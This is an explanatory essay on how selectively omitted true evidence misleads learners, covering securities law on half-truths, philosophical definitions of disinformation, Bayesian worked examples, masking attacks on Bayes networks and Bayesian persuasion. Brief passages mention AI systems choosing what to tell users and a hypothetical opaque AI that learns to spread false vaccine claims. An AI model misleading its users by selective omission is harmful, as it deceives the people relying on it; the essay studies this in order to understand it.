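# Misleading by Omission: Can Sophisticated Learners Be Protected from Selected Truths?

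## How true statements can mislead

Selective omission means withholding some true evidence to change what an audience concludes from the rest. A drug company does this when it publishes its successful trials but not the others, and an estate agent does it by describing the garden at length without mentioning the damp. Neither has to say anything false. Economists study the practice as a game between an informed party and an uninformed one. It also concerns philosophers and securities lawyers. More recently, AI researchers have become interested because an AI system learns from material that other people chose and then selects what information to give its users.

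The sender decides which pieces of evidence reach the learner, and may be a person, a state, a firm, a platform or an AI system. The learner (usually called the "receiver" in economics papers) is the person or machine that forms beliefs from that evidence. A sender can clearly mislead a learner who takes every true statement at face value. It is much less clear whether a sender can mislead a learner who knows the evidence has been selected and tries to correct for it.

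People disagree about how much everyday deception works by omission. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying* that misleading outlets, including fringe ones, mostly present true facts without the context that would keep them from misleading, and seldom invent facts. One of his examples is an article on the conspiracy site Infowars which claimed that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. The article relied on a real FBI table that listed zero murders for the town that year. The table was based on local police reports, and it omitted the deaths because state police had investigated the shooting.

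Alexander's evidence is too weak to support his title. He looked at examples readers sent him and a few search results, which cannot show how often lies occur. He also counts only invented facts as lies, not false conclusions, even though calling the shooting a hoax led to a $965 million defamation verdict against Infowars. Still, his cases show that some very misleading material rests on facts that would pass a check of whether what was said is true.

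### Lies, half-truths and silence

To lie is to say something one believes to be false, intending to mislead. Lying and misleading usually go together, but Don Fallis's *What Is Disinformation?* (2015) gives an example of each without the other. In the first, a man tells the police that his friend is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the friend is with his cousins outside the city. The friend has since moved to the cemetery, so the man has lied but the police have learned the truth. In the second, pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He misled them by truthfully answering, "Not far away."

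Athanasius told a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. He could also have said nothing. A good deal of money can depend on the difference between a half-truth and pure silence, as it did in the US Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned a subsidiary that ran storage terminals for bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations body, adopted a rule capping the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was in decline, and its stock price fell by around 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, alleging that this oil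 was the subsidiary's largest single product and that Macquarie had concealed this.

Item 303, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires companies to describe in their periodic filings any known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect their revenue. The SEC's Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements of material fact, as well as leaving out a material fact when "the statements made" would mislead without it. Does a company that breaches Item 303 by saying nothing also violate Rule 10b-5(b), so that investors can sue?

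The Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Under the definition it adopted, half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, while saying nothing is a pure omission.

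The part of the case most relevant to learners is an argument that the Court rejected. Moab and the US government pointed out that reasonable investors know about Item 303 and expect a filing to contain every known trend, so when a filing mentions none, they will conclude that there is none. The Court did not deny that investors read silence this way. It rejected the argument on legal grounds, because accepting it would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure. Congress had imposed liability for pure omissions in the statute on registration statements, but had not done so here. Silence can therefore mislead a sensible investor without amounting to fraud under this rule, though the SEC can still pursue the breach of Item 303 itself.

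The case then went back to the Second Circuit. In *Moab Partners, L.P. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation* (2024), the court upheld the dismissal of the claim about pure omissions and revived the claims about half-truths. Both kinds of claim concerned what Macquarie had not told investors about the same subsidiary.

Other courts have since had to decide when an omission is closely enough related to a statement to make it misleading. Katten's *The Post-Macquarie Securities Fraud by Omission Landscape*, a law firm's survey from February 2025, describes some of their decisions. An Illinois court found no half-truth when MoneyGram discussed its overall performance but left out alleged compliance failings, because the two had no meaningful relation. Amgen had described a tax dispute as "significant" and "substantial" without mentioning that the tax authority wanted billions, and a New York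 court found that disclosure neither clear nor complete. A Californian court ruled that investors had adequately alleged a half-truth by Acadia Pharmaceuticals, which they said had presented a clinical study's favourable findings and omitted negative information that contradicted them.

### Disinformation without falsehood

Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone, where "misleading" means likely to create false beliefs. Many people would say that disinformation has to be false, but under this definition true content can qualify. The company's presentation may therefore count as disinformation if the investors' account of Acadia is right. Fallis's examples include a television commercial that pitted Black Flag roach killer against a leading rival, using roaches bred to resist the rival's poison, and politicians who emphasise only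 certain facts.

Fallis uses the word "function" to exclude accidents. A message can acquire the function of misleading because its source intends it to mislead, or because the source systematically benefits when it does. The definition therefore covers a website that gains readers from conspiracy theories, even if its writers believe them, but not a satirical newspaper that fools a few readers. Omission can also turn an innocent message into disinformation later. Sources who see that people have drawn a false conclusion from their words often have a duty to correct it, and if they pass up the chance, the misleading is no longer accidental.

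Mona Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, thinks that the appeal to function is a dangerous mistake. She imagines an opaque AI system that learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines, although nobody designed it to do so and nobody benefits. She also imagines a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement. He reports that some scientists dispute climate change and the safety of vaccines, and the villagers start to hesitate when experts tell them otherwise. Simion counts both cases as disinformation, although neither has the function that Fallis requires and the journalist's reports are true.

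Her own definition looks at the effect on the audience. Content is disinformation in a given context if, in normal conditions, communicating it there tends to generate or increase ignorance. Ignorance here covers lost knowledge and weakened confidence in a truth as well as false belief. For a particular audience she offers a test in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries disinformation about a true proposition *p* if

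P(*p* given *r*) < P(*p*),

where P measures how strongly the evidence within the audience's reach supports *p*.

An obvious objection is that this test counts far too much as disinformation. Suppose Mary dislikes rain but is out walking in it. Anyone who truthfully reports the rain lowers the probability that she is out, so the test implies that they disinform the listener about Mary. Simion accepts this. She replies that people can disinform blamelessly, and that it would only be odd to complain about it when nobody had asked about Mary. This is a serious concession, because the same test also counts an honest trial of a useless drug as disinformation if it happens to come out well. The test therefore cannot by itself distinguish a sender who selects evidence from one who was unlucky.

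The two accounts help the study of omission in different ways. Simion's describes the harm, which is the same for the villagers whatever the journalist intended. Fallis's focuses on what the source wants and gains, which a learner must know something about before it can guess what the source is withholding. Simion also concludes that fact-checkers will miss much of the problem. A half-truth passes a check for truth, so catching it requires checking whether the sender left out anything relevant, which means knowing about things the sender never mentioned.

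### Filtered evidence and the clever arguer

How far should a true statement move someone who suspects that the sender has picked it? The standard tool for such questions is Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Even odds, 1 to 1, are 50%. When a piece of evidence comes in, one works out how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable if the claim were false, and divides the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio, and

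new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both kinds are equally likely at the start. A head is twice as probable with the first kind, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Three heads and no tails bring the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses this coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Someone flips it ten times and then reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the same report could make the probability that the coin favours heads almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker settled on those three flips before looking, the probability is 89%, as above. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails,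 so the odds are 8 to 128 and the probability is about 6%. If the speaker always names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, the listener learns only that at least three heads came up. That is 99.7% likely with a coin that favours heads and 70% likely with the other, so the probability is about 59%.

The Monty Hall puzzle illustrates the same point. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host then opens another door, revealing an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses. The contestant therefore has to consider how the host chose which door to open, and whether to open one at all, as well as the empty room behind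 it.

Filtered evidence is evidence that reaches a learner because of what it supports. Yudkowsky's example of someone who supplies it is the "clever arguer", whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave out things he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. He then points out more signs like this, each of which is sound evidence on its own. If there are enough signs to choose from, a buyer who simply adds them up will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

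The buyer's defence is to notice what the arguer does not say. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky says the buyer's confidence should start at 50%, rise with every point the arguer makes, and drop steeply at the word "therefore", because the buyer then learns that no more points are coming. Another commenter added that if lightning kills the arguer just after he announces his thesis, the buyer should stay at about 50%, since the arguer stopped because he died, not because he ran out of points.

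The blue stamp is still evidence, so the buyer would be wrong to ignore the arguer altogether. Yudkowsky warns that people can use "someone filtered that" as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome fact. The strength of the evidence depends on what else the arguer could have said.

### Four favourable trials

Suppose a company runs trials of a drug. Each trial comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.4 if it does not, independently of the other trials. The company cannot forge results but can hide them, so it shows every favourable trial and hides the rest. A learner who starts with even odds that the drug works sees four favourable trials.

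Imagine first a learner that takes the four results as they come. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so four of them give

1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75 ≈ 9.4,

or odds of 9.4 to 1. That is a probability of 9.4/10.4, about 90%.

Now imagine a learner that understands the company's policy and also knows that the company ran ten trials. It can work out that the other six went badly. An unfavourable trial has probability 0.3 if the drug works and 0.6 if it does not, so each one halves the odds, and six of them divide the odds by 64:

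9.4 / 64 ≈ 0.147.

The probability is 0.147/1.147, about 13%. The four published results are the same as before, and the company has told no lie.

Yudkowsky's steep drop appears here too. Suppose the company presents its favourable trials one at a time. Just after the fourth, when there may be more to come, the learner knows only that at least four of the ten went well. That has probability 0.99 if the drug works and 0.62 if it does not, so the learner should think the drug is about 62% likely to work. When the company stops, the learner can infer that only four went well, and the probability that the drug works falls to 13%.

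Most people who read about a drug do not know how many trials the company ran. A learner might fully understand the company's policy but think it equally likely that the company ran four trials or ten. It would then have to work out how probable it was, in each case, that exactly four favourable trials would appear.

| | If the drug works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran four trials | 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.240 | 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026 |
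| The company ran ten trials | 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.037 | 210 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.251 |
| Average, with both equally likely | 0.138 | 0.138 |

(The 210 is the number of ways four of the ten trials can be favourable. It did not appear earlier because it cancels when the learner knows that there were ten trials.) The two averages are almost equal, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and the learner stays at about 50%.

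This learner has taken the evidence into account and ends at 50% because four favourable results fit a good drug with a complete record about as well as a poor drug with six hidden failures. The exact figure of 50% is an accident of the numbers, but the ambiguity is real. If seven favourable trials had appeared, the learner would have known that there must have been ten trials and would have raised the probability to 86%.

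The learner at 90% is naive, meaning that it treats the evidence it sees as if nobody had selected it. If the company had run only four trials, 90% would be the right answer, so naivety does no harm when nothing is missing. The learners at 13% and 50% are both sophisticated, meaning that they model how the sender selects evidence and update on its choice of what to show. Both reason correctly, and they differ only in that one knows how many trials the company ran.

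The result of Simion's test for the company's report depends on the audience. Suppose the drug does not work. For a learner that knows about all ten trials, the report raises the probability that the drug does not work from 50% to 87%. For an audience that has no way to discover that anyone selected the trials, the same report lowers that probability from 50% to 10%.

Unlike the learner at 13%, the learner at 50% does not know how many trials the company ran. Better reasoning cannot supply that number, because this learner has already drawn every inference that its information allows. Learners might force the company to disclose it by treating every silence as bad news (economists call this unravelling). A competitor might uncover the six failures. Or, if the company had been required to enter each trial in a public registry before running it, anyone could see that there were ten.

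## How much control omission gives a sender

A drug company that publishes only its favourable trials wants doctors to believe that its drug works, whether or not it does. Control is a sender's ability to bring a learner to a target belief or action, whatever the truth is. Control is complete if, in every possible state of the world, the sender can select true evidence that brings the learner to the target. Otherwise it is a matter of degree, and one can measure it by comparing how often the learner reaches the target with how often the learner would do so after seeing all the evidence.

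In the earlier example, trials came out favourable 70% of the time for a working drug and 40% for a useless one. Suppose the drug is useless, the company has run ten trials, and doctors will prescribe the drug once they are 80% sure that it works. If the company reports only favourable trials, naive doctors who start at even odds pass 80% after seeing three, and ten trials of a useless drug produce at least three about 83% of the time. If the doctors saw all ten results, they would need at least seven favourable ones, which happens about 5% of the time.

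This company is trying to influence a single belief. A sender may instead target the learner's worldview, the general model it uses to interpret new evidence. For the doctors, this includes the figures of 70% and 40% and their beliefs about how companies and laboratories behave. A sender who convinced them that independent laboratories rig their trials would change how they interpret every later failure, of this drug and of others. Single beliefs are easier to study, and most of the exact results are about them.

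### Hiding facts from an unsuspecting learner

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, study how much a sender can change a learner's predictions just by hiding information. They use a two-stage Bayes network, a set of 0-or-1 variables in which the first-stage values determine the probabilities of the second-stage values. The sender sees all the first-stage values and may hide up to *k* of them (its masking budget). The learner sees the rest and uses Bayes' rule to predict the second stage. It knows the correct probabilities but not that the sender exists, so it treats a hidden value as missing by chance.

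The sender may want to make the learner's prediction as wrong as possible. In what Estornell and colleagues call a targeted attack, it instead wants the prediction to be as close as possible to one it has chosen, which is a formal version of control.

Imagine a machine with 1,000 components. Each is faulty with probability 0.0069, independently of the others, and a single fault will make the machine fail. On average there are about seven faults, and the chance that there are none is only about 0.1%. The seller has an inspection report that lists the state of every component. He finds seven faults in it, blanks out those entries and hands the rest to a buyer, who sees 993 sound components and seven blanks. If the blanks are accidents, the probability that all seven hidden components are sound is

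0.9931⁷ ≈ 0.95.

The buyer is therefore about 95% sure that the machine will work, when it is certain to fail.

This works because each fault is so unlikely. The buyer expects several faults among 1,000 components but hardly any among seven particular ones. The effect gets stronger as the number of variables, *n*, grows. Estornell and colleagues set the probability of a 1 at log(*n*)/*n*, which is 0.0069 for 1,000 variables. With a million variables there will be about 14 ones, and if the sender hides 14 ones, the learner is 99.98% sure that none of the hidden variables is a 1. They prove that in networks like this the average distortion approaches the largest possible as *n* grows.

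The paper's proof allows the sender to hide any fixed share of the variables, but the seller needs far fewer, since 15 blanks would cover all the faults about 99.8% of the time. A sender who can hide half the report can also mislead the buyer in the other direction. Suppose every component is sound and a competitor wants the buyer to expect a failure. If he blanks out 500 entries, the buyer will be 97% sure that at least one component is faulty.

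Estornell and colleagues built these networks to show how much harm omission can do. Hiding a few values would do much less harm if no single value mattered so much. The result also depends on the buyer assuming that the blanks are accidental. Estornell and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to real systems that don't account for adversaries, such as trading algorithms that learned from records of other traders' orders and proved vulnerable to fake orders.

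A little suspicion would help the buyer a great deal. Suppose she had started with a 1% chance that the seller blanks out every fault and a 99% chance that a clerk lost seven entries at random. If the clerk lost them, the chance that the other 993 components would all be sound is about 0.1%. If the seller hides faults, the chance of exactly seven blanks is about 15%. That makes her report about 145 times as probable if the seller is hiding faults, so she should now think the machine has about a 61% chance of being faulty, compared with the unsuspecting buyer's 5%.

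The seller's best choice is obvious here, since he only has to hide the faults. But Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best mask is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same holds for finding a mask that is even roughly as good.

Their proof starts from a well-known hard problem: deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In the proof, every first-stage value is 1, but the learner thinks a 1 is extremely improbable wherever it cannot look. Hiding a value therefore has almost the same effect as falsely reporting a 0. One second-stage value is 1 exactly when the formula is true. To convince the learner that this value will be 1, the sender has to hide a set of variables that makes the formula true when those variables are false and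 the rest are true. Finding that set means solving the formula, and a mask that fails to solve it achieves almost nothing.

This protects learners less than it might seem to, because it concerns the hardest cases. In what Estornell and colleagues call linear networks, each hidden fact moves the prediction by a fixed amount, whatever else the sender hides, so the sender can rank the facts by their effect and hide the top *k*. They also study networks in which a prediction depends only on how many of the relevant values are 1, as when a voter's opinion of a candidate depends on how many of her friends like him. The best mask is still hard to find in these networks, but a simple method that adds the most helpful fact to the mask at each step did well on randomly generated examples. A sender can also mislead people without finding the best mask.

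### Real studies in a misleading selection

The buyer could learn only from the seller, whereas policymakers can also listen to scientists directly. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses simulations to find out how much this protects policymakers.

The model is based on the tobacco industry. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. The committee also supported a respected scientist who had shown that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the industry by drawing attention to causes other than cigarettes.

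In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it on a number of patients and shares the results with some or all of the others. They all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Scientists who prefer A use A, so they produce no new evidence about B.

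The policymakers run no trials. They start out thinking B is probably worse, and each listens to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every study and passes on all the results that favour A and no others. The propagandist does not invent results or influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and examined the runs in which the scientists all became more than 99% sure that B was better. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists'. With one, under many settings, the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better, even though all the evidence they received was real.

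The propagandist relies on other people's experiments that favour A by chance. If B works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has about a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes and so favouring A. When twenty scientists each run such a study, about five of the studies will favour A in each round, and the propagandist shows all five to every policymaker. On average, a policymaker would have to see the complete results of about 16 of the 20 scientists for them to outweigh those five.

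Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients, the chance of a misleading result falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Policymakers are also harder to mislead when B is much better than A, because fewer studies wrongly favor A.

Adding scientists to a field can leave a policymaker more misled. If she has time to listen to only five, she still hears from only five when fifty more join, but the propagandist also passes her the newcomers' misleading results. A long scientific debate can hurt her too, because each round takes her further from the truth if the propagandist's selection outweighs what she hears directly from scientists.

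Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist pay for trials and publish only those that favour A. The trials are run honestly, but the propagandist does best by making them as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which B failed. A single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish.

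A journalist can unintentionally have a milder version of this effect. In another set of simulations, the policymakers heard only from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results picked at random or all of them. Balanced reporting never improved their beliefs compared with either alternative. Simion's village journalist makes much the same mistake by truthfully reporting that some scientists dispute climate change.

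The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model apply Bayes' rule to each study but ignore how it reached them. They even count a study twice if they receive it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say the policymakers update rationally on all the evidence available to them. When the researchers stopped the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

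Taking account of the selection would make a much bigger difference. If B were the worse treatment, working 45% of the time, about 10 of the 20 ten-patient studies would record fewer than five successes and so favour A. A policymaker who knows that all twenty scientists tested B, and that the propagandist passes on every result favouring A, should be reassured about B on receiving only five. Weatherall and colleagues mention that policymakers might adjust for filtering in a similar way, but they do not model it. Their simulations show what a propagandist can do to people who have good independent sources but do not account for the propagandist's selection.

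### From single beliefs to worldviews

The buyer and the policymakers understand the world correctly and are mistaken only about who chose their evidence. Changing how people understand the world could do more lasting damage, but there are no comparable theorems about it. The closest thing is a series of proposals that José Manuel Rodríguez Caballero, then at Université Laval, posted in 2022 to Foundations of Mathematics, an academic mailing list. He called them toy models.

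*Statistical inference of formal systems* (Rodríguez Caballero, 2022) treats worldviews as competing formal systems, that is, sets of axioms from which people deduce consequences. The audience asks which system is most likely to have generated the claims it hears. Suppose one worldview holds that most cats hate dogs and another holds that most do not. The audience then hears that a dog "was attacked by either another dog or by a cat". Neither worldview covers how dogs treat each other, so the claim favours the one in which most cats hate dogs. On this view, a conspiracy theory succeeds when it accounts for such claims better than any respectable worldview does.

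Rodríguez Caballero was thinking mainly of false stories, but his example also works as a half-truth. The report is still true if the attacker was a dog, so a sender who knew about the dog and left it out would have turned the audience against cats without lying.

His earlier post, *disinformation in a formal system as exploitation of the undecidability* (2022), describes how a sender might introduce a new worldview without contradicting anything the audience accepts. The sender keeps the familiar axioms and adds claims that those axioms can neither prove nor refute. False claims also work if refuting them takes more steps than a tired reader will follow.

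He also proposed a statistical version in *geometric interpretation of the expansion of an epistemology* (2022). The official account of events supplies a family of possible models, and the audience adopts whichever fits the data best. A sender enlarges the family by adding a new element to the story, and the best model in the larger family may answer the original question differently. For example, after a series of accidents at a factory, people may conclude that the equipment is unsafe. If someone introduces the possibility of a saboteur, the best explanation may become that the equipment is safe and a saboteur caused the accidents.

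A sender may not need to convince the audience of a particular alternative. In *Disinformation and proof length* (2022), Rodríguez Caballero distinguishes recruitment, which makes people believe the opposite of the truth, from confusion, which leaves them unable to decide. The tobacco industry's campaign aimed at confusion. In the same discussion, Vaughan Pratt objected to the model's assumption that the audience starts with no leaning either way. He argued that most audiences already lean towards the conventional view and that disinformation has to pull them away from it.

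Dennis Hamilton (2022), in *Shannon's information theory and foundations of mathematics*, raised the more basic objection that people do not share a worldview or agree about which facts are well grounded, and that confirmation bias influences what they accept as much as anything else does. He also doubted that anyone could recognise disinformation from its form alone, because a surprising truth may look the same. This is a serious problem for Rodríguez Caballero's later suggestion that one might detect disinformation by its unusual power to explain things, because a good scientific theory has that power too.

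In his reply to Hamilton (2022), also titled *geometric interpretation of the expansion of an epistemology*, Rodríguez Caballero said he used "worldview" to mean only a statistical model, and that people should judge his approach by whether it predicts the effects of disinformation. He had already conceded that human brains may not learn by statistical inference, and suggested the model might suit neural networks better. By October he was looking for collaborators with data to test it on. The proposals are therefore best read as suggestions about what a theory of worldviews might contain.

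*Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska et al., 2024) gives a less mathematical account, with some evidence from real events. People make sense of facts by fitting them into frames, such as stories or plans, which connect the facts and guide which ones people notice. A "deep story", a term from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, is a broad story that rests more on feelings and lived experience than on verifiable facts. Prochaska and colleagues propose that a community's deep stories determine which frames its members use. If so, anyone who can shape a deep story can influence how people interpret many later events, including those they hear about accurately.

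They analysed about 1,000 tweets about ten rumours from the US elections of 2020 and 2022. One concerned Maricopa County in Arizona, where vote-counting machines malfunctioned in 2022 and rejected ballots. Officials told voters to put these ballots in a box so that staff at another site could count them by hand. People posted stories and videos of rejected ballots and long queues. The problems were real, but the faults were unintentional and the box was part of the normal procedure. Many readers still took the posts as evidence of widespread fraud by Democrats. Some people switched from talking about fraud to talking about disenfranchised voters, but they continued to blame the same people.

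In 2020, politicians and influencers openly alleged fraud and helped build the story. In 2022, they made such claims far less often and instead shared events, leaving their audiences to interpret them.

These cases suggest that once people hold a worldview, a sender can do much to mislead them by stating true facts and omitting others. They are weaker evidence that omission can create a worldview, because the story of a stolen election grew out of false claims, including claims that Democrats were using mail-in voting to commit fraud. The study is also small, and the researchers chose rumours that fitted their subject. They did not compare believers in the deep story with other people who saw the same posts, so they cannot say how much difference the story made.

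### When the learner knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can have considerable influence even over a learner who understands both the world and the sender. In its example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

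If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to guilt, judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
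| Evidence points to innocence, judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for her to convict.

Her beliefs are right on average. She thinks guilt 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the other 40%, and

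0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%,

which is the true share of guilty defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility. As Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a learner like this is well calibrated. If one collected all the cases in which the judge thought guilt 50% likely, about half the defendants would turn out to be guilty.

The judge still convicts 30 innocent people. But her mistakes are not systematic like the unsuspecting buyer's, because she could not improve her verdicts by trusting the evidence more or less than she does. She makes them because she lacks information, and the prosecutor has arranged this to his own advantage. Without any investigation, she would have acquitted 30 guilty defendants instead, so she is right 70% of the time in both cases. The investigation has gained the prosecutor 60 convictions without making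 her verdicts more accurate.

Bayes plausibility also limits the prosecutor's control. Suppose the judge is at least *q* sure of guilt in a share *x* of cases. Her average belief must then be at least *q* × *x*, and since that average is 30%, *x* can be at most 0.3/*q*. With *q* at 50%, the limit is the 60% that the prosecutor achieves. If she insisted on being 90% sure, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases. The buyer with the seven blanks has no such protection and will be about 95% sure of a false conclusion every time the seller repeats the trick.

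The prosecutor's success also depends on knowing how likely the judge thinks guilt is before she hears anything. If she knew that only 29% of defendants were guilty and he designed his investigation for 30%, evidence of guilt would raise her estimate to about 49%, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem with an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know the prior probability of guilt.

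A stronger assumption is that the prosecutor commits himself to a known rule. He chooses the investigation openly, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and he cannot distort or conceal the result. He can omit information only by not asking certain questions. Kamenica argues that this is realistic in an American court. A prosecutor will gladly share evidence of guilt, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) he must disclose evidence that favours the accused. A school can commit itself through a grading policy that employers know. They then know how much a good grade means, even if the school has deliberately made its grades coarse to help weaker students find jobs.

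Kamenica also reports that a sender who may withhold findings does exactly as well as the committed prosecutor, as long as he publicly chooses how much to find out and cannot forge what he reveals. The judge can draw conclusions from a missing result if she knows the prosecutor ordered the test, just as a doctor can if she knows the drug company ran ten trials. If the prosecutor orders his tests in private, the judge has to guess what he might be holding back.

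## What even an ideal learner cannot recover

A learner who does not know what a sender may be holding back cannot always work it out by thinking harder, for two separate reasons. Sometimes the evidence the learner receives fits the truth and a false alternative equally well, so even unlimited intelligence cannot choose between them. In other cases the evidence would be enough for a mind with unlimited powers, but no computer program could work out everything it implies.

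### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, have different correct conclusions, and B contains all the evidence in A plus some more. An honest sender in A shows the learner everything, while a sender in B shows the same evidence in the same order and leaves out the rest. The learner receives identical material in both worlds, so it must reach the same conclusion in both, and that conclusion is wrong in at least one of them.

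The argument holds however the learner reasons. Randomizing its answer would not help, because the chance of answering "A" would be the same in both worlds, so a learner that is right 70% of the time in world A can be right at most 30% of the time in world B.

The learner who could not tell whether the drug company had run four trials or ten was in this position, though it could still work out the odds. If A and B start out equally likely, senders in A always show everything, and the learner thinks one sender in five would hide the extra evidence in B, then what it has seen is five times as probable in A as in B, and it should be about 83% sure of A. But that figure depends on the learner's assumptions about senders. If every sender in B actually hides the extra evidence, the learner will be 83% sure of A whenever it is in B, and nothing the sender shows it will correct the mistake.

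The argument fails if the sender in A can prove that nothing is missing, because the sender in B could not do the same. It also requires the two worlds to have evidence in common. If the learner only has to choose between the even numbers and the odd numbers, one true example is enough, however many others the sender hides.

### Learning in the limit

In 1967, Mark Gold studied what a learner can identify if it can collect evidence forever. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes his model as a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" in this model is a set of strings of symbols, so it can also stand for the set of facts that hold in a world. The learner knows which languages are possible. The adversary secretly picks one and shows its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every member must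 eventually appear. After each one, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right answer.

Gold's adversary cannot withhold evidence forever, but it can delay it, and delay alone is often enough to defeat the learner. Suppose the possible languages are the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards and every finite set that runs from 1 to some number. The adversary repeats 1 until the learner guesses the set that contains only 1. It then adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the learner guesses the set from 1 to 2, then adds 3, and so on. If at some stage the learner never guesses the current set, the adversary keeps repeating the same numbers, and the learner fails on that finite set. If the learner always guesses it, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, and the learner's guesses never settle. *Language Identification with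 Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) contains a general version of this argument, in which the adversary switches endlessly between a language and smaller languages inside it.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when the learner can identify the language. Each possible language must have what *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) calls a tell-tale set, a finite set of the language's members that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate within that language. The learner must also be able to find these sets. Even the regular languages, a simple class that machines with fixed memory can recognise, do not meet Angluin's condition.

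Permanent omission also defeats learners who do have tell-tales. For example, a learner might have only two candidates, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. With complete evidence, it can guess "multiples of 4" and change its mind if it ever sees a number such as 6. It never knows whether 6 will appear tomorrow, but it knows that 6 must appear eventually if it belongs to the language. Permanent omission removes that guarantee. If the language is the even numbers and the sender shows only the multiples of 4, this learner will settle permanently on the wrong answer. A learner who guessed "even numbers" from the same evidence would be wrong whenever the language was the multiples of 4 and the sender omitted nothing.

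According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Charikar and colleagues made the learner's task easier by letting it give a short list of candidates and counting it as successful if the list includes the right one. A list of two would be enough here, but the learner still would not know which candidate was true.

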